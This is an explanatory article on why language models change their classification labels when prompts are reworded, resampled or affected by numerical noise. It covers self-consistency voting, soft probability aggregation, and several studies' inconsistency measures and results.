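# Inconsistent predictions across prompt variants in large language models, and how averaging label probabilities can correct them

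## What counts as an inconsistent prediction?

A large language model takes a piece of text and computes a probability for every word that could come next. People also use these models as classifiers, for example to label a film review "positive" or "negative", or to decide whether one sentence follows from another. A prediction is inconsistent when the model gives different labels to the same input although nothing relevant to the right answer has changed. This can happen when someone rewords the instructions, reorders the examples, or simply runs the model again. If the question has one right answer, at least one of the conflicting labels is wrong, even if we don't know which. The usual remedy is to collect several answers and combine them, most often by a vote.

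In natural language inference, the model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis (Yes), contradicts it (No) or leaves the matter open (Maybe). *Explanation-aware Soft Ensemble Empowers Large Language Model In-context Learning* (EASE; Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) includes a case study in which the premise is that a Seattle firefighter is standing in front of his truck, and the hypothesis is that the man is standing in front of the ambulance. The correct label is No.

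### From a prompt to a label

A prompt is the text given to the model. The EASE prompt for this task starts with a one-sentence description, followed by up to 48 worked examples, each with a premise, a hypothesis and the right answer. It ends with the pair to classify, with the answer left blank. Researchers call this in-context learning because the model picks up the task from the examples in the prompt, without any change to its weights.

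The model computes probabilities for tokens (words or pieces of words), not for classes, so someone has to choose a word to stand for each class. Schick and Schütze (2020), in *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference*, call this assignment a verbalizer. They define it as an injective function from labels to the model's vocabulary, so every class gets a word and no two classes share one. The term has since come to mean the words themselves, so the verbalizers here are "Yes", "Maybe" and "No". Other words would work too, and Schick and Schütze tried "Right", "Wrong" and "Maybe" for the same three classes.

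At the point where the answer belongs, the model gives each verbalizer a raw score *s*. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

$$q(l \mid x) = \frac{e^{s(l \mid x)}}{\sum_{l'} e^{s(l' \mid x)}}$$

Here *x* is the input, *l* is one label and *l'* runs over all the labels. The results are the label probabilities, and the label with the highest probability is the argmax label. Some researchers skip the normalization over labels and use each verbalizer's probability among all the words in the vocabulary, so the probabilities need not sum to one. In one line of the firefighter example, Yes, Maybe and No get 0.369, 0.419 and 0.175, which sum to 0.963. The remaining 0.037 presumably went to other words.

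### Greedy decoding, sampling and temperature

Two standard methods turn a model's probabilities into an answer, and *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares them. In greedy decoding, the model outputs the most probable token at every step. In random sampling, it draws each token according to the probabilities, so a token with probability 0.3 comes up about three times in ten.

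Temperature controls how random the draw is. The software divides every raw score by the temperature *T* before applying the softmax. A low temperature widens the gaps between the scores and puts nearly all the probability on the highest-scoring option, while a high one flattens the distribution. By convention, temperature zero means greedy decoding.

The firefighter case shows how sampling can change a label. After the explanation "Ambulances are not fire trucks", the model gave Yes a probability of 0.001, Maybe 0.372 and No 0.614. If those are the probabilities at temperature 1 and only the three verbalizers can come up, sampling returns Maybe about 38% of the time at temperature 1, 33% at 0.7 (the EASE setting), 8% at 0.2, and never at zero. In the actual run, the model output Maybe, even though it had put most of its probability on No, the correct answer.

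### Answering first, explaining first, and voting

A prompt can call for the label alone, as above, or for a label and a short explanation. In the predict-then-explain format, the label comes first. Since the model produces text from left to right, the explanation can't influence the label. In the explain-then-predict format, better known as chain-of-thought prompting, the explanation comes first and becomes part of the text from which the model computes the label probabilities. The explanation can therefore lead the model toward the right label or away from it, depending on how good the explanation is.

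With greedy decoding, explain-then-predict yields one explanation and one label. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed sampling many instead. Their method, self-consistency, has three steps: write a chain-of-thought prompt, sample a number of explanations together with their answers, and keep the answer that occurs most often. With *N* samples, and *p<sub>j</sub>* for the answer in sample *j*, the final label is

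$$\tilde{y} = \arg\max_{y} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[p_j = y]$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if sample *j* gave the answer *y* and 0 otherwise. The explanations themselves drop out of the count. The bet behind the method is that sound lines of reasoning, however different, tend to end at the same answer, while mistakes scatter. It paid off handsomely on arithmetic. With 40 samples per question, Wang and colleagues raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%.

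Yu and colleagues sampled nine explanations for the firefighter example. These led to four Maybes, three Yeses and two Noes, so the majority vote was Maybe, which is wrong. After the explanation "Firetrucks and ambulances are different", No had a probability of 0.995. After the line quoted earlier, Maybe had a probability of 0.419 and Yes had 0.369. The majority vote counted both predictions equally. Soft probability aggregation, the alternative that EASE proposes, adds up the label probabilities instead.

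### Three kinds of conflict

"The model contradicted itself" can describe three different events, depending on what stayed fixed.

| Conflict between | What stays fixed | What changes | Possible under greedy decoding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt variants | The input | Wording, format or order of examples | Yes |
| Explanations sampled from one prompt | The input and the prompt | The explanation | Only through numerical noise |
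| The sampled label and the argmax label | The input, the prompt and the explanation | The random draw of the label | No |

Prompt variants are prompts that ask for the same judgment in different forms. The EASE study has three for this task, which use the phrases "can we infer the hypothesis", "does it follow that", and "can we conclude the hypothesis". A competent reader would answer all three the same way. Much smaller edits can also change a model's prediction. In *What Did I Do Wrong?*, Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024) show that GPT-3.5 reclassified a question after they added a grammatical article to the description of one class.

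Predictions can conflict even when the prompt stays the same, if the explanation changes. After "An ambulance is different than a truck", the model gave No a probability of 0.953. After "A Seattle firefighter is a man", it gave Yes a probability of 0.928. Both statements are true, but the second is irrelevant because it describes the man and not the vehicle. It still led the model to favor Yes. Choosing the label greedily would not have helped, because the most probable label differs between the two explanations.

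The Maybe sampled after "Ambulances are not fire trucks" is an example of the remaining type of conflict. The argmax label for that explanation was No, so the conflict came only from sampling. Yu and colleagues measure how often this happens with an inconsistency ratio, the share of cases in which the sampled label differs from the argmax label for the same explanation. In the firefighter example, the ratio is one in nine. This type of conflict is the easiest to fix if the label probabilities are available. Replacing the sampled label with the argmax label removes it entirely but doesn't affect the other two types.

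If an experimenter rewords a prompt and also samples at temperature 0.7, the labels will change, but it won't be clear how much of the change is due to the wording. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) therefore used deterministic decoding when they measured the effect of paraphrases in *Same Question, Different Answers*. Errica and colleagues likewise treat a model's uncertainty under one fixed prompt as separate from its sensitivity to rewording.

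Even with greedy decoding, a few conflicts can come from rounding rather than from differences between prompt variants. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which a chip adds a long list of numbers affects the last digits of the total. That order can depend on the type and number of chips, and on how many other requests the server is handling. When two tokens have nearly equal probabilities, a difference in the last digits can change which one ranks first. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports an experiment in which a large Qwen model received the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". When the company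 switched to routines that add in the same order regardless of server load, all 1,000 texts were identical.

This noise matters more for longer outputs. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small Qwen model over 32,640 prediction steps, once with each text alone and once in batches of 32. The top token changed at 62 steps, or 0.19%. All of these changes were among the 4.3% of steps where the two leading raw scores were less than 0.05 apart. A label predicted directly takes a single step, so noise can flip it only if two labels nearly tie. An explanation may take hundreds of steps, and one flip can change all the text after it. In the same study, without the study's remedy, 53.8% of solutions to maths problems differed somewhere between the two batch sizes. So a greedy explain-then-predict pipeline can still produce two explanations for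 one prompt, and occasionally two labels.

### Measuring inconsistency

Most measures of inconsistency are simple counts, and an invented example shows how they differ. A model using greedy decoding labels five premise–hypothesis pairs, once with an original prompt and once with each of three rewordings, B, C and D.

| Question | Correct label | Original | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
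| 2 | No | No | Maybe | Maybe | Maybe |
| 3 | Maybe | Yes | Maybe | Maybe | Maybe |
| 4 | No | No | No | No | Maybe |
| 5 | Yes | Maybe | Maybe | Maybe | Yes |
| **Accuracy** | | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Four of the five answers changed between the original prompt and D, even though the bottom row shows no difference between wordings. With D, the model got questions 2 and 4 wrong and 3 and 5 right, the reverse of its results with the original prompt, so the changes cancelled out. The measures below capture different aspects of this inconsistency, and all but the last come from Faghih and colleagues.

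| Measure | What it counts | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch rate | Questions where the original answer differs from the majority answer over the paraphrases | 2 of 5 (questions 2 and 3), or 40% |
| Share with at least two different answers | Questions where the variants do not all agree | 4 of 5, or 80% |
| Average accuracy | Correct answers over all questions and variants | 12 of 20, or 60% |
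| Accuracy on all variants | Questions answered correctly every time | 1 of 5, or 20% |
| Accuracy on at least one variant | Questions answered correctly at least once | 5 of 5, or 100% |
| Spread | Highest accuracy minus lowest accuracy over the variants | 0 percentage points |

The mismatch rate is the measure closest to what a user would notice, because it is the chance that their answer differs from the one most other phrasings would have given. It doesn't show whether the majority answer is more accurate, just as accuracy doesn't show how many answers changed. In the example, the majority answer replaces a right answer on question 2 and a wrong one on question 3, so majority accuracy is also 60%. Faghih and colleagues therefore report the two directions separately, and in their data one model had a mismatch rate of 23% with no change in accuracy.

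Work on prompt formats now commonly reports spread. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) notes that many researchers recommend giving a model's accuracy as a range over prompt variants, since a single score may reflect a lucky prompt. If D had also answered question 2 correctly, its accuracy would have been 80% and the spread 20 points. A large spread proves that wording matters, but the example shows how little can be concluded from a spread of zero.

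In the example, the 100% accuracy on at least one variant is weak evidence of knowledge. With three labels, someone guessing at random on four variants would hit the right label at least once with probability 1 − (2/3)⁴, or about 80%. Faghih and colleagues treat accuracy on at least one variant as a sign of latent knowledge, which the model can produce under the right phrasing. They argue that a lucky guess is very unlikely because their questions have open-ended answers, but that argument does not apply to a task with three labels.

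The number of variants also affects the results. When a variant is added, the accuracy on all variants can only fall or stay the same, while the accuracy on at least one variant, the share of examples with at least two different answers, and the spread can only rise or stay the same. These measures are therefore not comparable between a study with four variants and a study with thirty. They are also not comparable between studies that define "different answer" differently. For factual questions, Faghih and colleagues grade each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so two different wrong answers count as agreement.

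Errica and colleagues offer a graded alternative, called sensitivity, that needs no correct labels. They average the label probabilities for an input over the prompt variants, compute the entropy of the average (a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is), and divide by the logarithm of the number of classes. The result is 0 when every variant puts all the probability on the same label and 1 when the average is even over all the classes. If each answer in the example is treated as a probability of one, question 1 scores 0, each of the other four scores 0.51, and the mean is 0.41. Applied to full label probabilities, however, the measure would mix disagreement between prompts with uncertainty under each one. A model that split its probability evenly between Yes and Maybe under every variant would score 0.63, although the wording changed nothing. This problem barely affects Errica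 and colleagues' results, because they ran their models at temperature zero, where each of their 30 rephrasings in effect contributes one label.

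## How often does the answer change when only the wording changes?

The most detailed measurements come from Faghih and colleagues, who gave 13 models the same questions in several wordings. The models ranged from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and all used greedy decoding. The questions came from four benchmarks: SimpleQA (1,129 short factual questions, most of them obscure), TruthfulQA (511 questions that invite a popular misconception), GSM8K (989 grade-school maths problems) and MATH-500 (152 competition problems).

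GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, each time following a hint about sentence structure or tone, such as casual or polite. Faghih and colleagues discarded any paraphrase that shared 80% or more of its words with the original. They then asked GPT-4.1-mini whether the two versions were interchangeable, and used a separate entailment model to check that each version followed from the other. Five people compared about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the filters on 92% to 98% of them, depending on the benchmark. The average GSM8K problem kept about eight paraphrases.

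The labels in this study are grades of correctness rather than classes, so a model that gives two different wrong answers to a problem counts as consistent. This hides a lot of variation in weak models. Across two randomly chosen wordings of a GSM8K problem, the smallest Qwen model's grades differed 23% of the time, but its numerical answers differed 42% of the time. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 8% and 10%.

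### Steady accuracy, unsteady answers

Rewording usually moved a model's accuracy by less than 5 percentage points, and never by more than 7.3. Individual questions were much less stable. The mismatch rate, which compares the original grade with the majority grade over the paraphrases, reached 23%, and up to 47% of the question sets contained conflicting grades. The smallest Qwen model holds both records. GPT-4.1 did better, but its results show the same contrast between accuracy and individual answers:

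| GPT-4.1 (%) | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, original wording | 38.3 | 76.3 | 94.0 | 94.4 |
| Average accuracy over wordings | 37.4 | 73.7 | 89.7 | 90.5 |
| Accuracy of the majority answer | 38.4 | 75.1 | 93.6 | 90.9 |
| Mismatch rate | 13.9 | 9.1 | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Sets with conflicting grades | 29.7 | 21.0 | 15.1 | 7.7 |
| Correct on at least one wording | 49.2 | 85.7 | 96.5 | 96.5 |
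| Correct on all wordings | 25.0 | 58.5 | 87.2 or 70.0 | 88.1 or 84.6 |

On SimpleQA, the majority answer was almost exactly as accurate as the original one, yet the grade changed on 13.9% of the questions. The flip rates in the paper's appendix imply that about 4.3% of all questions changed from correct to another grade, and about 4.4% changed from another grade to correct. On the remaining 5% or so, the model switched between giving a wrong answer and declining to answer.

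GSM8K shows a different pattern. A single paraphrase cost GPT-4.1 4.3 points of accuracy on average, but the majority answer lost only 0.4. So the model often failed on one or two paraphrases of a problem while solving most of the others. (A few faulty paraphrases would produce the same pattern; more on that below.)

The figures for conflicting grades are probably too low. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 was correct at least once on 85.7% of the questions and correct every time on 58.5%. It must therefore have given both a correct answer and some other answer on 27.2% of the questions, but the paper's main table reports conflicts on only 21.0%. The maths benchmarks have a similar problem, since the appendix gives two different values for accuracy on all wordings. For the smallest Qwen model on GSM8K, the appendix's flip data imply conflicts in about 65% of the sets, well above the headline 47%. The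 mismatch rates agree with the flip data, so they are safer to quote.

Faghih and colleagues believe the gap between the last two rows of the table is latent knowledge. If so, seeing several wordings at once might help. They tested this on part of SimpleQA by telling seven models to paraphrase each question before answering. Six of the seven gave more correct answers, but much of the gain came from attempting more questions. GPT-3.5 went from 9.2% to 12.3% correct, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. GPT-4.1's result was more encouraging, as its correct answers rose from 39.4% to 41.8% with almost no increase in wrong ones.

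### Bigger models and longer reasoning

Six sizes of Qwen 3, each run with reasoning mode off and on, allow a fairly clean comparison of mismatch rates with and without reasoning. In this mode, also called thinking mode, the model writes a long chain of thought before it answers. The table gives the rates in percent, first without reasoning and then with it.

| Parameters | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
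|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 9.1 → 28.4 | 21.9 → 20.0 | 17.7 → 12.5 | 23.3 → 11.5 |
| 1.7 billion | 21.8 → 13.7 | 23.1 → 17.7 | 11.4 → 7.2 | 11.9 → 1.6 |
| 4 billion | 20.3 → 18.8 | 19.0 → 10.9 | 5.7 → 3.8 | 7.3 → 3.0 |
| 8 billion | 16.3 → 20.2 | 15.7 → 8.0 | 4.8 → 2.8 | 8.4 → 2.2 |
| 14 billion | 16.3 → 19.2 | 11.7 → 9.9 | 3.3 → 3.1 | 5.6 → 2.9 |
| 32 billion | 15.0 → 20.5 | 13.7 → 9.5 | 4.1 → 3.1 | 6.2 → 2.1 |

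The mismatch rate falls sharply as models grow to about 14 billion parameters, at least on the two maths benchmarks and TruthfulQA. Reasoning lowers the rate at every size on those three benchmarks, but raises it at four of the six sizes on SimpleQA. This is probably because the models don't know most of the answers to SimpleQA (the largest gets about 4% right), so they waver between guessing and declining, and reasoning can't supply the missing facts. The comparison is a little rough because the reasoning figures are based on fewer questions, for example 262 instead of 382 for the 8-billion-parameter model on TruthfulQA.

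A model can have a low mismatch rate just because it rarely answers. Qwen 2.5 7B's rate on SimpleQA was only 1.8% because it declined to answer 97% of the questions.

In October, *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to 21 models and added two benchmarks. One tests whether models call software tools correctly. The other is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Reasoning made Qwen 3 less stable on MMLU. Averaged over the six model sizes, accuracy fell by only 3 points, but the share of questions that the models got right under every wording fell from 51.6% to 40.6%. The 8-billion-parameter model gained 6.2 points of accuracy but lost 4.4 points on this stricter measure. Longer reasoning therefore does not always reduce sensitivity to wording, even if it helps with maths.

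The October study also shows that picking the more accurate model doesn't guarantee steadier answers. Among 164 pairs of models with accuracies within 3 points, there were 40 pairs (24%) in which the more accurate model had the smaller share of questions it answered correctly in all wordings.

### Rewording compared with running the model again

Some of these changes might have happened without any rewording. To test this, Faghih and colleagues gave four models seven wordings of each of about 400 questions from three benchmarks, and sampled five answers per wording at temperature 0.7. They then compared how likely two answers were to differ in correctness when the wording was the same and when it was different.

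Changing the wording produced more disagreement between answers than repeating the same wording in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. For Qwen 3 8B on TruthfulQA, answers disagreed 6.6% of the time under the same wording and 17.2% of the time under different ones. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B on SimpleQA, where the model got only about 1% of the questions right, so few correct answers could become wrong.

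Asking a question once in each of five wordings, instead of five times in the same wording, raised the chance of at least one correct answer by 1.1 to 9.7 percentage points and lowered the chance that all five were correct by 0.5 to 11.3 points. Repeatedly sampling from one prompt therefore makes a model look more reliable than it will be for users who phrase questions in their own words.

When Faghih and colleagues reran four models on the full GSM8K set with greedy decoding and identical settings, 1.2% to 2.3% of outcomes changed. This variation is small compared with a mismatch rate of 15%, but not compared with one of 3%.

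### When the answer is a class label

MMLU is closer to classification because the model chooses one of four options. On 37% of the questions, the median model in the October study was right under some wordings and wrong under others. On 11.3% of the questions, the result under the original wording differed from the majority result. Both figures are still based only on whether answers were right, so they don't count a switch from one wrong option to another.

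The same median model answered 87.2% of the MMLU questions correctly under at least one wording, but random guessing would do about as well, since each question has four options and a typical question had seven wordings.

Errica and colleagues studied classification on five datasets, including RTE (whether one text entails another), CommitmentBank (a three-way task much like the firefighter example) and TREC (what type of thing a question asks for). Llama 3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o labelled every input at temperature zero under 30 versions of the task description, with the input itself unchanged. This differs from rewording the question and is closer to what a developer does when editing a prompt.

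The sensitivity score, defined in the previous section, measures how widely the labels for one input vary across prompts. With a plain task description, Llama 3 scored 0.157 on RTE and 0.018 on CommitmentBank, while Mixtral scored 0.195 and 0.203. These scores don't show how often the answer changes, because very different rates of change can produce the same average. With two classes, an input scores 0.21 if one prompt in 30 produces a different label from the rest, and 1 if the labels split evenly. An average of 0.157 could therefore mean that three-quarters of the inputs each had one prompt with a different label, or that 16% of the inputs had an even split and the rest never changed.

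A companion measure, consistency, compares two inputs that belong to the same class. If *p*(*c* | *x*) is the probability of class *c* for input *x*, averaged over the prompts as for sensitivity, the consistency of two inputs *x* and *x′* is

$$C(x, x') = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{c} \left| p(c \mid x) - p(c \mid x') \right|$$

If every prompt labels one question Number, but half the prompts label another Number and half label it Description, the consistency is 0.5. This measure helps to identify the source of errors. When sensitivity and consistency are both high, the same rewordings cause the same mistakes throughout a class, so the prompt probably needs work. When consistency is low, the model or the task may be the cause. Llama 3, for example, had a consistency of 0.479 on a dataset of scientific papers from the Web of Science. It gave nearly the same labels whatever the wording (a sensitivity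 of 0.043), but many of them were wrong (an accuracy of about 63%).

Adding one worked example per class cut sensitivity on RTE to under 0.05 for both Llama 3 and Mixtral. Both models also became more accurate, with Llama 3 rising from 57% to 82%. But lower sensitivity did not always come with higher accuracy. On CommitmentBank, the same change cut Mixtral's sensitivity from 0.203 to 0.017, while its accuracy fell from 67% to 65%.

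Accuracy can't be measured on opinion questions. Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt*, asked five models 200 such questions, each with five paraphrases, and allowed only the answers Yes, No and Neither. Their consistency rate (unrelated to the measure above) is the share of a question's paraphrases on which a model gave its majority answer for that question. DeepSeek Reasoner, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 90% to 91%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B scored lower.

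With five prompts per question, a score of 90% means that, on average, one answer for every two questions differs from the most common answer to its question. If no question has more than one such answer, half of the questions have conflicting answers. If these answers are concentrated in as few questions as three labels allow, about 17% of the questions do.

The raw rate also makes a model that nearly always gives the same answer look more consistent than it is. A model that randomly answered Yes to 90% of questions would agree with itself 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing by the largest possible difference. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Between original questions and paraphrases, kappa was 0.64 to 0.67 for the three steadier models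 and 0.31 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. Alhetelah and Ahmad conclude that training and reasoning design matter more than model size, but five models are too few to show this, and the paper gives the size of only one.

*Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for AI content moderators, shows that rewording can also shift the overall balance of labels in some small open models. On XSTest, a set of prompts for catching over-cautious models, Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 97% of the harmless items under the base prompt and 49% under a reworded policy, so at least 48% of those items must have changed label. The rate rose only from 21% to 24% for Qwen 2.5 7B and from 34% to 35% for Gemma 2 9B. Swapping the letters of the two options affected Gemma more than rewording did. On another benchmark, the swap cut its false alarms from 26% to 4% but raised its misses from 6% to 46%.

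### Models released in 2026

Most of the models discussed so far date from 2025 or earlier, and the evidence on newer ones is patchy. The broadest test with a recent model is *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026). Developers often use one language model to judge the output of another, and the researchers tested five such judges on an original prompt and four rewordings, at a temperature near zero. The tasks included answering yes-or-no questions about chatbot replies and scoring the correctness of answers from 1 to 5.

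The researchers report Fleiss' kappa, which extends the idea of Cohen's kappa to more than two raters (here, the five prompts). The average over models and tasks in their main table is 0.40, although their text also gives 0.24. Kimi-K2.5, the newest of the five models, averaged 0.47, against 0.42 for the much older GPT-4o. When the researchers ran one fixed prompt five times, kappa was 0.89, so numerical noise explains little of the disagreement.

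The task made more difference than the model. The average kappa was 0.69 for judging whether an answer stuck to its source material (0.90 for Kimi), but only 0.31 for judging whether a chatbot reply was understandable (0.15 for Kimi). Subasic and colleagues also compare GPT-4o with GPT-5.1, but they measure how well the two models agree with each other, which is little evidence of how either would respond to a rewording.

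Newer models look more consistent in a small study of moral judgments. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 on ten pairs of equivalent scenarios, with and without reasoning. Every model gave the same binary verdict to both versions in nine or ten of the ten pairs. Reasoning didn't help, as Claude and DeepSeek each changed their verdict on one pair with it and on none without it. With only ten pairs, the margin of error is about 20 points, so these results are compatible with a true rate of changed verdicts of either 2% or 20%.

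*Global Automation Atlas* (2026) used a larger sample and found less consistency. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite kept its original two-way label on 84% to 89% of 1,000 job tasks, depending on the rewording.

Faghih and colleagues' October study includes GPT-5.4-mini with its reasoning mode off. On tool calls, its average accuracy across wordings was about the same as Qwen 3 1.7B's, but its successes were concentrated on fewer questions. It was 9.6 points more likely to succeed on all of five wordings and 6.8 points less likely to succeed on at least one. A developer who can detect failures and retry might prefer the Qwen model, while one who can't would be better off with GPT-5.4-mini.

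Changing more than a prompt's wording can have large effects. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether contract clauses contained a promise not to sue. It answered "yes" to 304 of 308 clauses (98.7%) with a standard prompt that included worked examples, but to 45.5% with a simpler prompt, so more than half of its answers changed. The true share was about half. Because the two prompts also contained different information, this result doesn't isolate the effect of paraphrasing.

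*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports that four models showed no statistically reliable change in how often they made the choice under study across 262 reworded prompts, which two 2026 models had checked for equivalence. But these are overall rates, so flips in opposite directions would cancel out, as they do with accuracy.

The older figures for grade-school maths are probably too high for current models, because the mismatch rate falls steeply as models improve. For judgments with fuzzy criteria, the results for Kimi-K2.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite suggest that rates of 10% or more are still normal. None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026, so any figure for those would be an extrapolation.

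### Do the paraphrases mean the same thing?

All of these rates measure inconsistency only if rewording the prompt didn't change its meaning. If it did, a different answer may be correct.

The July data for GSM8K show signs that some paraphrases changed the problem itself. People disagreed with the filters on 7.6% of the GSM8K pairs, the highest share of any benchmark. Average accuracy also fell by 3 to 6 points for all 13 models, even though their original scores ranged from 63% to 95%. We would expect such a uniform drop if a few percent of the paraphrases had left out a number or a condition, because even a perfect model would be marked wrong on those.

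Faghih and colleagues repeated the GSM8K analysis with GPT-5 as an additional judge, and human agreement rose to about 97.7%. The mismatch rate fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. It barely changed for weak models, falling from 13.7% to 13.1% for Llama 3 8B and rising from 17.7% to 18.8% for the smallest Qwen model. They conclude that their findings survive stricter filtering. This is true of the weak models, but the filtering removed between a third and a half of the measured inconsistency for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, and more than a quarter for GPT-4o and the largest Qwen model.

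GPT-4.1-mini's remaining mismatch rate is close to noise. It was 1.4% under the stricter filter, and rerunning the model on the original wordings in the October study changed 1.0% of the grades. The two numbers come from different samples of questions, so the comparison is loose, but it gives little reason to think that wording still matters much for good models on easy maths.

Opinion questions are harder to paraphrase without changing their meaning. One of Alhetelah and Ahmad's original questions is "Do you believe higher education should be provided at no cost to students?" A paraphrase of it is "Would it be fair to make university education accessible without financial burden?" Someone who favors generous loans and grants over free tuition could reasonably answer No to the first and Yes to the second. One of the two authors checked all 1,000 paraphrases alone and corrected about 7% of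 them, but this paraphrase was kept.

The judging prompts have the same weakness. One version that Subasic and colleagues print asks whether a reply is "understandable", and another asks whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". The second is stricter, because a clumsy reply can be understandable without being easy to comprehend. When people rated how closely the tasks in pairs of these prompts matched, the average was 76 out of 100, which is high but doesn't show that the prompts mean the same thing.

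People are also sensitive to wording, though less than the models, so human agreement on the same rewordings is a fairer standard than perfect agreement. Subasic and colleagues had ten freelancers work from the reworded prompts and found a Fleiss' kappa of 0.80, twice the models' average in the main table. (They put the human scores on a 0-to-1 scale. If they rescaled a statistic that runs from −1 to 1, the ordinary kappa would be 0.60, still well above the models.) They also cite an earlier study in which rewording the guidelines lowered agreement between human annotators from 0.81 to 0.72.

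Sometimes labels vary because the instructions are incomplete. Errica and colleagues listed the ten TREC questions on which Llama 3's labels varied most, and all ten asked for a date, such as when the telephone was invented. The prompt hadn't said which class dates belong to. After they added a sentence assigning dates to the class Number, the average sensitivity of the ten questions fell from 0.61 to 0.21. Some of that drop is expected because the questions were chosen for their extreme scores, but probably not all of it. Clarifying the instructions was a better fix here than taking a vote across the rewordings.

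However, meaning drift can't explain all of the inconsistency. Stricter filtering barely changed the weak models' mismatch rates. The October study used two newer judges as well as the entailment filter, and people agreed with the filters on 97% to 98% of the pairs they checked. The median model still got more than half of the TruthfulQA questions right under some wordings and wrong under others.

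### The rates side by side

The figures in this table measure different things, so they are not interchangeable. They also exclude inconsistency from sampling labels under a fixed prompt, which accounts for the 10% to 15% inconsistency ratio in the EASE study.

| Source | Models and task | What the figure counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faghih and colleagues, July | 13 models, four benchmarks | Questions where the original grade differs from the majority grade over paraphrases | 2% to 23%; GPT-4.1: 3% to 14% |
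| Faghih and colleagues, July | 13 models, four benchmarks | Questions with at least two different grades | 4% to 48%, probably too low |
| Faghih and colleagues, October | 20 models, MMLU | Questions right under some wordings and wrong under others | Median 37% |
| Faghih and colleagues, October | Qwen 3 8B, TruthfulQA, temperature 0.7 | Pairs of answers that differ in correctness | Same wording 6.6%, different wordings 17.2% |
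| Errica and colleagues | Llama 3 70B, RTE, plain prompt | Spread of labels over 30 prompts, from 0 to 1 (not a rate) | 0.157 |
| Alhetelah and Ahmad | Three steadiest of five models, opinion questions | Answers that differ from the majority answer to the same question | About 9% to 10% |
| Subasic and colleagues | Five judge models | Agreement between five prompts beyond chance, where 1 is perfect (not a rate) | Average 0.40 |
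| *Global Automation Atlas* | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, two labels | Job tasks whose label differs from the original, per rewording | 11% to 16% |
| Madur | Five models, moral verdicts | Pairs of equivalent scenarios with different verdicts | 0 or 1 in 10 |

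## Why does a model contradict itself on the same input?

Rewording a prompt nearly always shifts the label scores a little. Whether the predicted label also changes depends on the margin, the gap between the two highest scores.

### Small margins

With two labels, the probability of the leading label depends only on the margin *d*:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

A model can give different answers to rewordings of the same input when its top two labels have nearly equal probabilities. Suppose the labels are Yes and No, and the logit for Yes is 0.1 higher. The probabilities are then 0.525 for Yes and 0.475 for No. A rewording that shifts the logit difference by 0.2 toward No flips the label, even though each probability changes by only 0.05. If the logit for Yes is 3 higher, the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, and the same shift lowers Yes only to 0.94, so the label doesn't change.

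A single answer should therefore give some warning of whether a paraphrase will change it. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability*, tested this on yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, using a fine-tuned version of MedGemma-4B, a Google model that reads medical images. Their warning signal was entropy, which for two labels is

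$$H = -p \log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

With natural logarithms, entropy peaks at 0.693 when the two labels are equally probable. It is 0.692 when their log probabilities differ by 0.1 and 0.19 when they differ by 3.

One study computed the entropy of the model's answer to each question, then checked whether any of about five paraphrases changed that answer. It measured how well entropy predicted these changes using AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random question whose answer changes has higher entropy than a random question whose answer doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1. Entropy scored 0.82 on both datasets, one with 861 questions and one with 196. Leaving out paraphrases that changed the clinical question, such as "Can you rule out X?", made almost no difference.

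With two labels, entropy and the margin rank answers identically, so some link between entropy and flipping was bound to appear. The study measures how strong that link is, and entropy still misses many unstable questions. When the model answered only the 80% of questions with the lowest entropy, the flip rate fell from 12.1% to 5.7%, but those questions still included almost two-fifths of the unstable ones. Fine-tuning had also made the model much steadier, since the original version flipped on 74% of the larger dataset.

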